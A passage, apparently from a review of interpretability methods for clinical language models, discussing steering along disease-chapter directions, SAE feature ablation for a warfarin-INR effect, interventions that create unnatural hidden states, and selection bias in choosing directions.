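A final experiment tested whether the projections predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles three times, with no assigned role, with a matching specialist role and with an unrelated role. Before collecting ratings, the researchers predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer with the stronger projection onto the musculoskeletal direction, relative to all 17 directions. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student then compared the answers without knowing the roles.

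Excluding ties, the raters agreed with the prediction in 56 percent of 194 judgments, which is not significantly better than chance. Agreement was 45 percent in the half with the smaller differences in projection, 66 percent in the half with the larger differences, and 76 percent (38 of 50) in the top quarter. The planned analysis included a breakdown by type of comparison but not by size of difference, so the 76 percent is promising but needs to be tested on a new sample. The p-values also treat the judgments as independent, although both raters judged the same answers.

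Nobody changed a direction in this experiment, so it is evidence that information can be read from the direction, but not that the model uses it. An answer that drifts off topic would project more weakly onto the direction and would also please clinicians less. Agreement was highest, at 64 percent, when one answer came from the unrelated specialist and the other had no assigned role. It was 48 percent when the matching specialist was compared with no role.

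### From chapters to single diagnoses

The circulatory chapter includes heart failure, stroke and varicose veins, so a direction for the chapter may say little about any one of them. Suppose that each of n equally common diagnoses in a chapter has an offset s + eⱼ, where s is common to the chapter and eⱼ is specific to the diagnosis. The chapter's offset is then

$$s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

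If all these parts are equally long and at right angles to each other, and the chapter has ten diagnoses, the chapter direction has a cosine of about 0.10 with the specific part of any one diagnosis. Steering along the chapter direction therefore pushes the model towards circulatory diagnoses in general and hardly favours heart failure over stroke.

The results therefore don't show whether the model has separate directions for single diagnoses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose chapters partly because they doubted that the models' states would distinguish thousands of specific codes. A test of a heart failure direction would need comparison notes and wrong directions from the same chapter. For example, adding the heart failure direction should raise the probability of "heart failure" more than it raises that of "atrial fibrillation", and more than adding the atrial fibrillation direction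 does. Some diagnoses would have too few notes for this test, since the whole congenital chapter had only 78.

### Removing INR features from FlatASCEND

Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether certain SAE features produce the rise in INR after warfarin in FlatASCEND, a much more specific target than a disease chapter. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) describes how they measure that rise. They copy a patient's history up to a treatment decision, insert warfarin in one copy and a comparison treatment in the other, and have the model generate hundreds of possible futures for each. The effect is the difference in INR change between the two copies. With 500 patients it was +0.052, on a scale where 1 is a step from one fifth of the INR range to the next.

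The model learned this from records, so the effect need not reflect pharmacology. In the same model, insulin raised blood sugar, presumably because doctors give insulin to patients whose blood sugar is high.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to set its activation to zero and replace the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction. But the reconstruction loses about 10 percent of the variance, and that loss can hide the effect of a few features. Sainsbury and colleagues instead used what they call delta mode, which adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions:

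$$\hat h = h + \big[W_{\text{dec}}(z \odot m) + b_{\text{dec}}\big] - \big[W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}\big]$$

Here m is 0 for the removed features and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The constants cancel, so this simplifies to

$$\hat h = h - \sum_{i\ \text{removed}} z_i\, d_i$$

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. If no features are removed, the state does not change at all. Delta mode reduced the noise by a factor of about 86.

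This differs from the ablation formula, which subtracts the whole projection. In the earlier SAE example, a patient at (3, 4) activated only the combined feature for troponin and white cells. Removing the inactive troponin feature in delta mode leaves the patient at (3, 4), while ablating the troponin direction moves the patient to (0, 4). Removing INR features could likewise have little effect because other features also carry information about INR.

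Sainsbury and colleagues ran four experiments on features linked to high INR and repeated each with 10 to 20 random sets of features. The table shows how much the warfarin effect changed. A negative number means the effect shrank, as expected if the features produce it.

| Layer and method | INR features | Random sets, average | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
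| Layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled-down activations | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

All four results lie within the range of the random sets, though the second and fourth are at its edge. The INR features had a larger effect than the random average in three experiments, but one of these was the full reconstruction, where the warfarin effect grew instead of shrinking. A better argument for the features is that the three experiments other than the full reconstruction all gave a more negative result than the random average.

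With so few random sets and patients, the experiments could hardly have produced a convincing result. An effect more extreme than those of all 10 random sets has a one-sided p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, and with 20 sets it is 0.048. The experiments used 200 patients. In the companion paper, the warfarin effect in the intact model was not detectable with 200 patients (p = 0.717) but was with 1,500 (p = 0.0002). The change of −0.140 is nearly three times the size of the original effect of +0.052, so that intervention probably disrupted more than the link between warfarin and INR. Repeating the experiments with 1,500 patients and several hundred random sets, matched to the INR features by how often they are active, could give a clearer answer.

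### States that no patient produces

An intervention can create a hidden state that never occurs with real inputs. Suppose the states of real patients fill a circle of radius 1 around their average. Taking the first coordinate from a patient at (1, 0) and the second from a patient at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the average and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen for almost any shape. They also found that mean-difference vectors and SAE reconstructions produce such shifts away from real states in practice.

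They consider the shift harmless for most purposes if it does not affect later layers, just as u does not affect the risk score in the three-dimensional example, but a serious problem if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use. In that case, the output may change as expected for the wrong reason.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. In clinical terms, suppose a network receives a severity score x and computes the hidden state (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

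If we copy the projection onto the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a donor with severity 3 into a patient with severity 1, the patient's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3, the donor's severity. For real patients, the output depends only on the third number, which this direction doesn't include, yet by the usual standard this result shows that the direction represents severity and that the model uses it. The output changed because the two patients differ in the first number, and the intervention converted that difference into a change in the second number, which is normally dormant.

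Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model chooses between two names. Copying a single learned direction in one layer's neurons removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, while copying all of that layer's neurons increased the preference by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, its effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. Other researchers dispute how often such illusions occur.

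The chapter directions should be less vulnerable, since they act on the residual stream and come from averages. A dormant coordinate has the same average in every group, so a difference of means has no component along it. Strong steering can still push neurons in later layers beyond their normal range. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes more generally that a successful intervention does not necessarily validate an interpretation of how the unmodified model works.

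Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't change the models' answers. The researchers then trained directions to change the answer in a task about choosing "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 percent of the directions' successes came mainly through the planted pathways. Checking whether the altered state was close to natural ones did not reveal these cases, and the common distance measures did worse than guessing on this task.

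In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.2 percent did for mean-difference vectors. This is reassuring for the chapter directions, but the check misses nearly all cases in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. It caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases of this kind, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those in which single neurons left their normal range.

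### Choosing whatever has the largest effect

Selecting a direction for its large effect can inflate that effect even without a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine why changing a hidden state along a learned direction often affects the output more than copying the entire state. On one benchmark, the direction typically scores two to three times as high. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If two patients' states differ by (3, 1) and the score is the first coordinate minus the second, copying the whole state changes the score by 2. Copying only the first coordinate changes it by 3, because the second coordinate's difference is no longer subtracted. A search for large effects will favour such parts, so a larger effect is not evidence that the direction isolates the concept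 better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole state as a baseline, since that involves no search. In the chapter study, this would mean replacing the state at the last position with the state from a note in another chapter. If steering changed the answer more than this replacement did, the extra change would come from the choice of direction, layer and strength.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate notes, which avoids the most common selection error. But they tested the random directions only at the settings that worked best for the chapter directions. As with concept activation vectors, a fairer control would repeat the whole search for a layer and strength for each random or permuted-label direction.
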